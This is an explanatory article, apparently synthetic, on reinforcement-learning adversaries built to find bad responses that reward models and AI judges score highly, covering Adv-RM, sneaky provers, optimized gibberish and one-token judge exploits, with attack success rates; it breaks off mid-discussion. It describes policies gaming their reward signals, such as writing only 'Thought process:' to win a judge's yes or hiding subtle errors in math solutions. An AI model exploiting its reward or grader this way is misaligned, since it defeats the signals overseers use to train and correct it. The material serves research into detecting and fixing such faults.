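# Reinforcement-learning adversaries trained to exploit reward models

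## What is a reinforcement-learning adversary, and what does it attack?

A reward model is a neural network that, given a prompt and a response, predicts how much people would like the response and expresses this as a single number. Developers of language models use it in place of human raters because a training run needs far more judgments than people could supply. Its predictions are imperfect, and a language model that learns to raise its score sometimes does so with responses no rater would have approved. A reinforcement-learning adversary is a language model deliberately trained to find bad responses that one particular reward model, its target, scores highly.

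### From preference pairs to a training signal

A reward model starts from comparisons. For some prompt *x*, an annotator looks at two responses and marks one as better (y⁺) and the other as worse (y⁻). The standard recipe, as Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, set it out, relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns that gap into a probability, and the reward model R learns by minimizing, on average over all the pairs,

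loss = −log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) )

The loss is small when the better response scores well above the worse one, and it grows when the order is wrong. A lead of 0.4 points means a prediction that 60 percent of people would prefer the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent. Since only the gaps between scores enter the formula, the score has no natural zero or unit. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 to 100 prompts averaged 17.48 on one reward model and 8.12 on another from the same series, a difference that isn't evidence about quality.

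Next comes reinforcement learning. The language model in training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. What the algorithm maximizes is

E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

π is the policy, and π₀ is the fine-tuned language model from which training starts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of π₀, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. The penalty is used because a reward model is most reliable on text that resembles its training data. As the policy moves further from π₀, its responses become less like the text on which anyone has checked the scores.

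Two other kinds of scorer do the same job and have the same weakness. A process reward model scores each step of reasoning instead of the finished answer. Its uses include checking steps, choosing among candidate solutions, guiding a search and training policies (*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, 2026). An AI judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare responses. Its verdict can also serve as a reward, for instance 1 for "yes, this matches the reference answer" and 0 for "no".

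The score is only a stand-in for quality, partly because the annotators compared a limited set of responses and the reward model has to extrapolate to everything else a policy might write. Any measure that correlates with quality can also stop doing so once something optimizes for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions, a robot that uses more bleach has cleaned more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may simply pour it down the drain.

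### What makes an attacker an adversary

The reward model stays fixed while the adversary trains, so whatever the adversary finds is a flaw in that particular model.

The adversary submits responses to the target reward model and gets scores back. It doesn't need the model's weights or its gradients, the derivatives that show which small change to a response would raise the score most. Some other attacks do use gradients, including some of the attacks on process reward models in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026).

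The training reward sets the adversary apart: it is high only when the target reward model gives a bad response a high score. True quality can't be looked up during training, so the adversary's builders supply a quality signal, such as a known correct answer or, in the Adv-RM method of Bukharin and colleagues, a second reward model.

A toy case shows how much the combination matters. Suppose a prompt has just four possible answers.

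| Answer | Target's score | True quality | Score minus quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Correct but padded | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The prompt repeated | 1.2 | −2.0 | 3.2 |
| Gibberish | −1.0 | −2.5 | 1.5 |

Ordinary training favors the padded answer because the target scores it highest. This is a mild flaw in the target, since the user still gets a correct answer with some extra words. An adversary rewarded according to the last column learns to produce the repeated prompt, which is useless but which the target scores above the correct answer. Neither kind of training favors the gibberish, the worst of the four answers, because the target correctly gives it a low score.

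The KL penalty makes the serious fault even harder to see. For a single prompt, the policy that maximizes the objective above gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting policy gives the correct answer 60 percent of the time, the padded one 38 percent, gibberish 1.9 percent and the repeated prompt 0.1 percent, and β is 0.1. After training, it gives the padded answer 97 percent of the time, the correct one about 3 percent, and the repeated prompt roughly once in 3,000 responses. Someone reading samples from this policy would notice the padding but probably miss the other faults.

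Suppose the developers fix the fault they saw by retraining the target until the padded answer scores 0.9. Feeling safer, they then cut β to 0.02. The same arithmetic now puts the repeated prompt at 97 percent. This other fault was already there, but it took a small change in the training conditions to expose it.

The numbers are invented, but the third row resembles a real case. Bukharin and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading open reward model of 2024, could give high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt.

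The low score in the table's fourth row holds for gibberish that nobody has optimized, and perhaps only for that. Zhang and colleagues fed random token sequences to a newer model from the same developer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and got an average score of −3.42. They then trained a policy to find gibberish that scored better. The policy wrote text, a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary turned each token into an unrelated one, and the target's score for the result became the policy's reward. The scrambled responses averaged −18.15 before training and +43.78 by the end, when all 800 test responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. This attack is a borderline case of an adversary as defined here, because the scrambling makes the output bad and the policy's reward contains no quality signal.

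### Two neighbours

An ordinary policy can also learn to exploit its scorer without anyone intending it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that arose while the researchers were training a policy on reasoning questions. An AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept returning yes. When the researchers later submitted "Thought process:" alone as the answer to questions from a multi-subject benchmark, the same judge accepted it 67 percent of the time.

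The output looks like an adversary's work, but the training was different. That run rewarded any answer that got a yes, empty or not, and an empty answer was an easy way to get one. If good answers had been equally easy to produce, training would not have steered the policy away from them. An adversary's training does, because good answers earn it little or no reward. It can therefore keep searching after an ordinary policy has found an answer that scores well enough.

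The other related model is the red-team model, which writes prompts instead of responses. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The question writer's reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the chatbot's reply was to be offensive. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty at its weakest setting raised the share of questions that drew offensive replies from 3.7 percent to more than 40 percent.

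This red-teaming method resembles the adversary's and also treats the model under attack as a black box. But it attacks the chatbot and uses the classifier only to score the replies. Faults in the classifier therefore produce false alarms, which Perez and colleagues discussed as a limitation. An adversary against a reward model searches for exactly this kind of fault. A red-team model could conceivably drift into asking questions whose harmless replies the classifier wrongly flags as harmful. It would then be in the same position as the policy that learned to write "Solution".

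### Why a fixed set of pairs misses these faults

Researchers usually grade a reward model by how often it correctly orders responses whose ranking people already know. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of this kind with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score the one correct response above three others, so guessing yields 25 percent. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best result in the paper's table, 84.1, but it later scored optimized gibberish above GPT-5's responses in 800 out of 800 comparisons.

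The two results are compatible because accuracy is an average over the benchmark's answers, while training pushes a policy toward the highest-reward output among everything it can write. The benchmark's wrong answers are the kind that language models and people write, such as a subtle factual error, an ignored instruction or an off-topic reply. If one test item in 10,000 contained a repeated prompt, a reward model that failed every such item would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and a test with 1,865 prompts would most likely contain no such items.

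Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) formalized and proved this intuition in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Suppose the outputs of some bad behavior have a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model can give those outputs the top score, be exactly right about everything else, and still have an average error below ε. The policy that maximizes its score will then behave in the bad way. If the data cover every possible output, a low enough error rules this out, but the error required shrinks with the probability of the rarest output, which is minute for language. A KL penalty does not remove the problem in general.

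Lukas Fluri's blog post *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions* gives the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous requests with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data looks like that, so scoring such answers wrongly barely raises the reward model's training loss. Fluri notes that this is a worst-case analysis. Neural networks often do much better than their worst case, and it is still an open question how far the theorem explains failures seen in practice.

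Experiments suggest that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts the quality of the policies trained against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data in which they had flipped different shares of the labels. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and trained policies against the others. More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several samples and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder. But reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. Malik and colleagues report good agreement between their benchmark and later performance, but they also warn against simply choosing the top-scoring reward model for reinforcement learning.

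One remedy is to train a policy against the reward model and examine the answers it produces. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run the gold standard but prohibitively expensive, so they built a set of cheaper proxy tests. Even a full run can miss flaws, as in the toy example, where the policy settled on padding and the repeated prompt went undetected. An adversary is also trained against the reward model, but its goal is to find bad answers that score highly.

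### A proposal from 2016

The idea predates the language models it is now applied to. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues observed that a learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, in which the system is powerful and explores while the reward function is static. Under the name "adversarial reward functions", they suggested making the reward function an agent as well, one that would search for situations that the learning system rated as highly rewarding but a human would label as poor. They added that this agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the one it checked. They listed this as one of several possible approaches and did not build it.

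In that version, the searcher works on behalf of the reward function and a person labels what it finds. Researchers later built something closer to what Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which was to train agents to find weaknesses in a reward model, much as a security red team probes a network. A user would review the failures and add them to the training data. Leike, Krueger and colleagues worried that this might require too much data to be practical.

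Bukharin and colleagues similarly objected that the 2016 scheme would be expensive and difficult to run with human annotators in the loop. They believe their own adversary was the first to attack leading reward models without relying on human knowledge of the models' weak spots. Its training loop has no annotator and uses the second reward model to determine what counts as bad.

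## How is an adversary rewarded for finding answers that score high and are bad?

An adversary's reward combines the target reward model's score with a quality signal, which is harder to get. If developers had a signal that was right about every response to every prompt, they would train their language models on it and wouldn't need a reward model.

An adversary's quality signal can be wrong about many responses, as long as its mistakes differ from the target reward model's, or it can work only on a narrow set of prompts, such as arithmetic problems with known answers. But the adversary will then find only the faults that the signal can expose.

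### Scoring every response twice

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, uses a second reward model to estimate the quality of a response. Two reward models usually give similar scores to familiar responses and different scores to unfamiliar ones, so they treat a wide gap between the scores as a sign that a response lies outside the training data. They assume such a response is poor because it differs so much from the expert answers in that data, though an unusual answer can also be very good.

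Raw scores from two reward models have no common unit, so Adv-RM first rescales each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, giving R₁ for the target and R₂ for the second model. The simplest objective would be to maximize the gap between them while keeping R₁ above a threshold T(x). Bukharin and colleagues set T(x) to the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to prompt x. The threshold has to vary with the prompt because adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change a reward model's training loss. The same score may therefore be high for one prompt and low for another.

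That simple objective has a flaw. The gap can also be wide when both models rate a response highly and merely disagree about how highly. Bukharin and colleagues therefore replaced the gap with R₁ − λR₂, where the weight λ is typically greater than 1, so that a low score from the second model counts for more than a high score from the target. The adversary's full reward is

R_adv = R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ > T(x)

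R_adv = R₁ − C, otherwise

The constant C is meant to make every response that misses the threshold earn less than any response that clears it. Bukharin and colleagues tried weights of 8, 10 and 12 and set C to −25. That C has to be read as a penalty of 25, because taking "minus C" literally would add 25 points to every failure and defeat the stated purpose.

The table applies this reward to four invented responses to one prompt, with a threshold of 0 and a penalty of 25.

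| Response | R₁ (target) | R₂ (second model) | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −7.8 |
| Good answer that the target overrates | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| Answer with nonsense in the middle | 0.4 | −2.1 | 2.5 | 21.4 |
| Pure nonsense | −0.2 | −3.0 | −25.2 | −25.2 |

At a weight of 1, the overrated good answer earns the most, and an adversary would learn to write something that a user might be quite happy with. At a weight of 10, the answer with nonsense in the middle wins by more than 27 points, and the target's score hardly matters once it is above the threshold. So Adv-RM in effect searches for the worst response that the target still scores above the starting policy's average, rather than the response with the highest score.

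Pure nonsense gets the penalty because the target correctly scores it below the threshold. Its reward still includes the target's score, R₁, which is useful early in training because failed responses earn more as their scores approach the threshold. For example, a failed response with a target score of −1.5 would earn −26.5.

The penalty of 25 doesn't quite guarantee the intended order. At a weight of 10, a response that both models score at 3.0 earns −27, less than pure nonsense earns. This probably does little harm, since the adversary should avoid responses that both models rate so highly anyway.

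### From rewards to a trained adversary

Adv-RM trains the adversary with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. For each prompt the adversary writes k responses, and the algorithm compares the reward rᵢ of each one with the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

The result, Aᵢ, is the advantage. The algorithm adjusts the adversary's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of Aᵢ. It needs the comparison because a reward of −6 is poor on a prompt where the adversary usually gets 20 but good on one where it usually gets −25. Leaving a response's own reward out of the average keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

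Adv-RM uses four responses per prompt. Suppose the four in the table came from one prompt, with λ at 10. The answer with nonsense in the middle got a reward of 21.4 and the other three averaged −13.0, so its advantage is the difference, 34.4. The advantages of the others are −2.1 for the overrated good answer, −4.5 for the plain good answer and −27.7 for pure nonsense. After the update, the adversary is a little more likely to write a normal-looking answer with nonsense in it. Subtracting the average also removes most of the problem with prompt-specific constants, since a constant added to all four rewards cancels out.

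The adversary starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and produces many responses of very mixed value during training. A filter keeps only those that clear the threshold and whose R₁ − λR₂ has a z-score above 1.96, meaning it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for responses from the starting policy. If R₁ − λR₂ followed a bell curve for the starting policy's responses, about one in 40 of them would have a z-score above 1.96.

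### How much each part contributes

To measure the parts separately, Bukharin and colleagues built a synthetic setting in which they could look up true quality. They used an existing reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold reward and relabeled preference pairs with it. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on those labels, differing only in the random seed that set the data order. One model was the target, and the other supplied the quality signal.

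Under the paper's strict test, an attack succeeds if the target scores the response above the starting policy's average and the gold reward puts it more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average. The paper describes this cutoff as the bottom 5 percent of the starting policy's responses, although on a bell curve it would be the bottom 2.5 percent. The results below are for 128 prompts.

| Version of Adv-RM | Strict success |
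|---|---|
| Full method | 92.91% |
| Without filtering | 73.27% |
| Without unequal weights | 16.41% |
| Without the threshold | 0% |

The invented responses above suggest why the last two figures are so low. With equal weights, the adversary can earn a high reward from good answers that the target overrates, but these fail the strict test. Without the threshold, nonsense would earn −0.2 + 30 = 29.8 at a weight of 10, more than any other response in the table. The adversary would learn to write text that both models score low, which doesn't reveal a flaw in the target.

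The ablation table doesn't show whether each row removes one component or also everything removed in the rows above it. If the removals are cumulative, some of the fall to 16.41 percent is due to the missing filter. Either way, the filter seems to matter least. An adversary with the right reward already succeeds on nearly three prompts in four, and filtering mostly discards its failures.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested the method's assumption that disagreement between reward models indicates poor quality. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on the adversary's responses. The target's scores were similar in the two sets, so they don't explain the difference in correlation. They conclude that disagreement is informative when it is large but nearly useless when it is small. They therefore argue against the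 common defence of subtracting disagreement from the reward during ordinary training, since on most responses this may just add noise.

There are two reasons to be careful with the −0.70 correlation. The adversary's responses cover a much wider range of disagreement than ordinary ones, which by itself tends to strengthen a correlation. More importantly, the second model in this experiment was trained on the gold reward's labels, so it isn't surprising that the two agree about terrible text. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked three published reward models, they had no second model trained on labels from the human annotators who would judge the responses. The assumption still appears to have held reasonably well, since the annotators mostly agreed that the adversary's responses were worse.

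### Errors that both reward models share

Suppose the target reward model gives a useless kind of answer a score of 2.0. If the second model also scores it 2.0, the adversary's reward at a weight of 10 is 2 − 20 = −18, the same as for an excellent answer with those two scores. RLOO will therefore steer the adversary away from this exploit whenever it is sampled alongside an answer with a higher reward. Bukharin and colleagues list as a limitation that their method may miss bad responses that all the reward models rate highly.

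The second model can also err in the other direction and give a good response a terrible score, which earns the adversary a high reward for something that isn't an exploit. This mistake is much easier to catch because the response appears in the adversary's output, where a person can read it and see that nothing is wrong. An error that the second model shares with the target doesn't show up there, so when an adversary finds nothing, the target may be sound or may have the same faults as the second model.

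How often reward models share errors depends partly on how they were trained. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. The 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

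The reward models' scores diverged once one of them was used to pick the best of many candidate responses. Models from other pretraining runs scored its choices clearly lower than it did. Scores from models that shared its pretraining run were higher, so those models shared some of its errors. Larger models showed the same gap.

This matters for choosing a second reward model. The two reward models in Adv-RM's synthetic setting shared a base model and a dataset and differed only in the order of the data, so they were about as similar as two reward models can be. The attack still succeeded on over 90 percent of prompts, which suggests that even very similar models have many errors they don't share. The experiment doesn't measure how many errors they do share.

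The attacks on published models used pairs of models that were less closely related. Against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the second model was Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has a different developer and base model. The same Nvidia model provided the signal against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which also comes from Nvidia, and an unnamed in-house model provided it when the 70-billion-parameter model was the target. If models with common origins share errors here as well, the search could find fewer of the target's errors when both models came from Nvidia.

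Separate pretraining doesn't remove the problem, though. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies against groups of five reward models, each from a different pretraining run. These groups were more robust than single models, but the policies still found flaws that all the members shared. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Summarizers became too wordy when the reward measured summary quality and too brief when it measured factual accuracy.

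*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure with models from four different developers. A policy built on Qwen3-4B-Base was rewarded with the average log-probability of "yes" that it and three frozen models, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, gave when judging its solutions. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but the policy apparently still found strategies that worked across the evaluators. This suggests that taking the second model from another developer doesn't guarantee independent errors. It doesn't prove that one trick fooled all four evaluators equally, because an average is easier to exploit than a rule that all four must agree.

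Some errors that reward models share may come from their training data. If annotators tend to prefer replies that agree with them, every reward model trained on their choices can learn to favor flattery, whatever its architecture. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) criticize Adv-RM on roughly these grounds in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They argue that disagreement between two reward models is ineffective against exploits such as flattery and cheating on coding tests because both models have the same biases from their training data. They offer this as an explanation for Adv-RM's weaker results in their comparison, but those results don't measure shared errors directly. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that a second model trained on similar preferences is unlikely to reveal such errors.

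### Known answers and the sneaky prover

A quality signal that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences avoids this blind spot. On a math problem with a known answer, a program can check whether a solution ends in the right number, however persuasive the solution looks. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used this kind of signal to build an adversary in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), the year before Adv-RM.

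The researchers mainly wanted a strong language model to write solutions that weaker models and people could check. They used grade-school math problems and two models from the GPT-4 family. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the same pairwise loss as a reward model. The much larger model, the prover, wrote solutions under one of two instructions. When told to be "helpful", it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. When told to be "sneaky", it earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. The verifier stayed fixed while the prover trained, so in each round the sneaky prover was an adversary learning to exploit a fixed target. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the provers' latest solutions.

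Kirchner and colleagues compared three ways of combining the verifier's score and the answer check into a reward. The table shows the reward a sneaky prover would get under each for four solutions to one problem. The numbers are invented, and the average verifier score is 0.5.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Relative reward | Correctness-gated reward | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but convincing | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
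| Right and convincing | 1.7 | −1.2 | −2.0 | 1.7 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.4 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

The relative reward, which the paper calls signed relative convincingness, subtracts the average score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. Above the average, the reward is the solution's margin over the average, made negative if the solution is right. The correctness-gated reward is closer to Adv-RM's, with the two conditions swapped. A solution's score counts only if the solution is wrong, and any right solution gets −2. The third option is the verifier's score with no quality signal, as in ordinary training against a reward model.

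Both rewards that use the answer check score a wrong but convincing solution highest, but training went differently under each. The correctness-gated reward favors even an unconvincing wrong answer over any right one, so the easiest way to improve is to get the answer wrong. The sneaky prover learned to do this quickly, and its solutions became convincing only slowly. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers also settled into different styles, which let the next verifier tell them apart without learning any mathematics. The relative reward gives no credit for a wrong answer unless the solution is also convincing, and it worked best for the researchers' purposes.

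Other attacks used separate sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one. For the two rewards with an answer check, an attack counted as successful once 95 percent of the sneaky prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored those as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Provers trained on the relative and score-only rewards could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of the compute until the fourth round. The adversary in these experiments was far larger than its target, whereas Adv-RM's 8-billion-parameter adversary attacked reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters.

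The sneaky prover's exploits also look quite different from Adv-RM's. In early rounds its solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones tended to have a single flaw in otherwise sound work, such as an equation that misstated one sentence of the problem. GPT-4 rated short portions of these solutions, and the average rating rose from round to round while the lowest stayed very low. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution also became worse at spotting the errors, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

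The form of the quality signal may be part of the explanation. An answer check is all or nothing, so a sneaky prover earns no extra reward for being more wrong and does best with the least noticeable mistake. Adv-RM's reward keeps rising as the second model's score falls, which pushes the adversary toward text that is as bad as possible. Such an adversary is good at showing that a reward model scores nonsense highly, but it has little incentive to find subtle errors.

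### Refinements and limits of the answer check

A sneaky prover needs the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it. A prover that can't solve the problem may give the right answer by accident, and even one that can must solve it before hiding the result. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) gave the sneaky model the correct answer so it didn't have to solve the problem. Their model rewrites another model's solution, which was right only 57 percent of the time on test problems, so without the correct answer the rewriter would often be unable to determine whether to keep the solution's answer or change it.

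Kim and Lee train with RLOO and four samples per prompt, as Adv-RM does, but scale the reward differently. For each group of four, they convert the verifier's probabilities into log-odds and rescale these to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A sneaky solution gets −2 if its answer is right or its score is at or below the group's average. Otherwise, it gets its rescaled score. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the rewriter and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, the sneaky model needed more steps to find convincing errors in the second round than in the first. Both models were small and dated by 2026, and the problems were again grade-school math.

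The same signal can work on single steps of reasoning. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* by Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), a generator receives +1 for a wrong step that the process reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects and −1 for a correct step. An automatic comparison with a reference solution determines which steps are wrong.

Known correct answers can also be used to test an adversary that is prompted rather than trained. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to hard science questions and told to argue for a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that didn't know about the deception, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. With a second prompt, which also told Sonnet that the verifier was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the count was 18, a difference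 that could easily be chance. The paper notes that these figures cover only two prompted strategies and don't limit what an adaptive opponent might achieve. Reinforcement learning would produce such an opponent by adjusting its strategy according to the reward it gets from the verifier's responses.

Bukharin and colleagues object that the sneaky prover works only where a rule can check the result, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot, such as requests for a wedding speech or for advice about a difficult colleague. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and can only suggest that training on problems with known answers might carry over to other problems.

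Even in mathematics, the check covers only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through absurd reasoning counts as correct, so an adversary is not rewarded for finding that a verifier accepts such reasoning. Checking individual steps helps, but it requires a trusted solution for every problem as well as an answer.

### Signals for open-ended prompts

For prompts without a known answer, the adversary can use either a second reward model or the scrambling attack of Zhang and colleagues, which works on any prompt. The scrambling attack needs only the target reward model's score, so it avoids the problem of a second model making the same errors as the target.

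The scrambling doesn't strictly guarantee a bad answer, because a policy could in principle learn to write gibberish that the scrambling turns into good English, and its reward wouldn't discourage this. In practice the outputs remained repetitive fragments in several languages, presumably because a policy that starts out writing normal sentences would have to change a great deal to write in such a code. The method also finds only one broad class of fault. It can't show, for example, that a reward model prefers flattery to an honest answer.

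Beigi and colleagues reward their adversary, the Hacker, with the target's score plus a bonus for responses that a detector reading the target's internal activations classifies as genuine. Because the bonus doesn't reward low quality, a high-scoring response that really is good can earn as much as a well-hidden exploit. A separate step identifies which of the Hacker's responses are exploits by comparing their activations and scores with those of responses that annotators preferred or rejected. Unlike Adv-RM, this approach needs access to the target's internals, so it can't attack a reward model that returns only scores.

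## How often do these attacks succeed, by whose judgment, and at what cost?

An adversary trained to lower a second reward model's score will appear successful by that score whether or not its responses are bad. Researchers therefore need a separate measure, the gold reward, to judge whether an attack succeeded, and the published success rates depend heavily on which gold reward they chose.

### Two definitions of success

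Bukharin and colleagues grade attacks on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Call the adversary's response y₁, an ordinary response y₂ and the gold reward G. By their standard criterion, an attack succeeds if

R₁(x, y₁) > R₁(x, y₂) and G(x, y₁) < G(x, y₂)

An attacker can meet this criterion by accident. Suppose the target and the gold reward agree on 80 percent of pairs of ordinary responses. If someone picks two ordinary responses at random and calls one an attack, it will "succeed" 10 percent of the time, because half of the disagreements go in the required direction. An attacker who tries many slight variants of a response and keeps the one with the highest target score may succeed more often, even if none of the variants is bad.

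The ablation results above used the strict criterion, which mostly rules out such accidents because the response's gold reward must be far below the starting policy's average (a z-score under −1.96). Two responses of nearly equal quality can't meet this criterion, whichever is ranked higher.

The table shows the results on 128 held-out test prompts in the synthetic setting.

| Attack | Standard success | Strict success |
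|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Over-optimized policy | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 0% |
| StyleAdv | 0% | 0% |
| Response to a different prompt | 0% | 0% |

The over-optimized policy is an ordinary policy trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. StyleAdv uses a language model to rewrite responses in one of five styles, including Shakespearean English and biblical prose.

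TextFooler shows why the strict criterion is needed. Its synonym swaps mostly preserve a response's meaning but make the wording slightly worse, so the target and the gold reward sometimes rank the original and altered responses differently. None of the swaps made a response bad enough to count under the strict criterion. TextFooler and StyleAdv are also weak baselines here, because they were designed to change a classifier's output while preserving the text's meaning, whereas an attack on a reward model has to produce a worse response.

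Adv-RM's perfect score is also partly due to a second reward model, trained on the gold reward's labels, that the attacks on published models did not have.

### Three published reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models of 2024 and had four human annotators and two large open language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B, compare the responses. The annotators rated about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which response, and could call a pair equal. The AI judges rated responses to 128 held-out prompts. Each compared every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times. All the figures use the standard criterion.

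| Target | Attack | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Over-optimized policy | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| | Over-optimized policy | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
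| | Over-optimized policy | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |

Adv-RM succeeds more often than the other two attacks on every target, according to every judge. The order of the other two depends on the judge. On the Skywork model, TextFooler succeeds much more often than the over-optimized policy according to DeepSeek-R1, much less often according to Llama 405B, and equally often according to the human judges.

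The exact percentages are less certain than they look because the samples are small. The human figures for the two Nemotron models are consistent with 44 successes in 53 pairs and 41 in 52. The 95 percent intervals would then be roughly 71 to 91 percent and 66 to 88 percent, so there is no real evidence about which model is easier to fool. For the Skywork model, Bukharin and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate with a standard error of zero. The usual formula always gives zero when every attempt succeeds, but 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 93 percent (the exact 95 percent lower bound). They claim in their introduction that success rates exceed 80 percent, but the rate for the 340-billion-parameter model is slightly below that by human judgment.

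The human ratings also don't measure how bad the responses were. Annotators only had to judge the adversary's response worse than the ordinary one, so a small defect would be enough. The other two attacks don't look for bad responses, and their human success rates of 13 to 24 percent give a rough idea of how often such a method meets the standard criterion anyway.

### One attack, three success rates

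The results for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model are harder to interpret because the judges disagreed. The attack worked 83 percent of the time according to humans, 71 percent according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24 percent according to Llama 405B. With samples this small, the gap between the humans and DeepSeek-R1 could be chance, but the gap between the humans and Llama 405B is far too large for that.

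A formula that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, applied to attacks on chatbots helps to interpret it. If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes. Both can change with the target, even when the judge's overall accuracy doesn't. In one of their examples, two systems each have a true success rate of 50 percent and the judge labels about 80 percent of each system's outputs correctly, yet its labels give a success rate of 46 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other.

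If the human verdicts are correct and Llama 405B never counts a failure as a success, it recognized about 29 percent of the real successes against the 70-billion-parameter model (24/83) and 99 percent of those against the Skywork model. So it did badly only on the 70-billion-parameter model's exploits, which consisted of gibberish in the middle of long answers.

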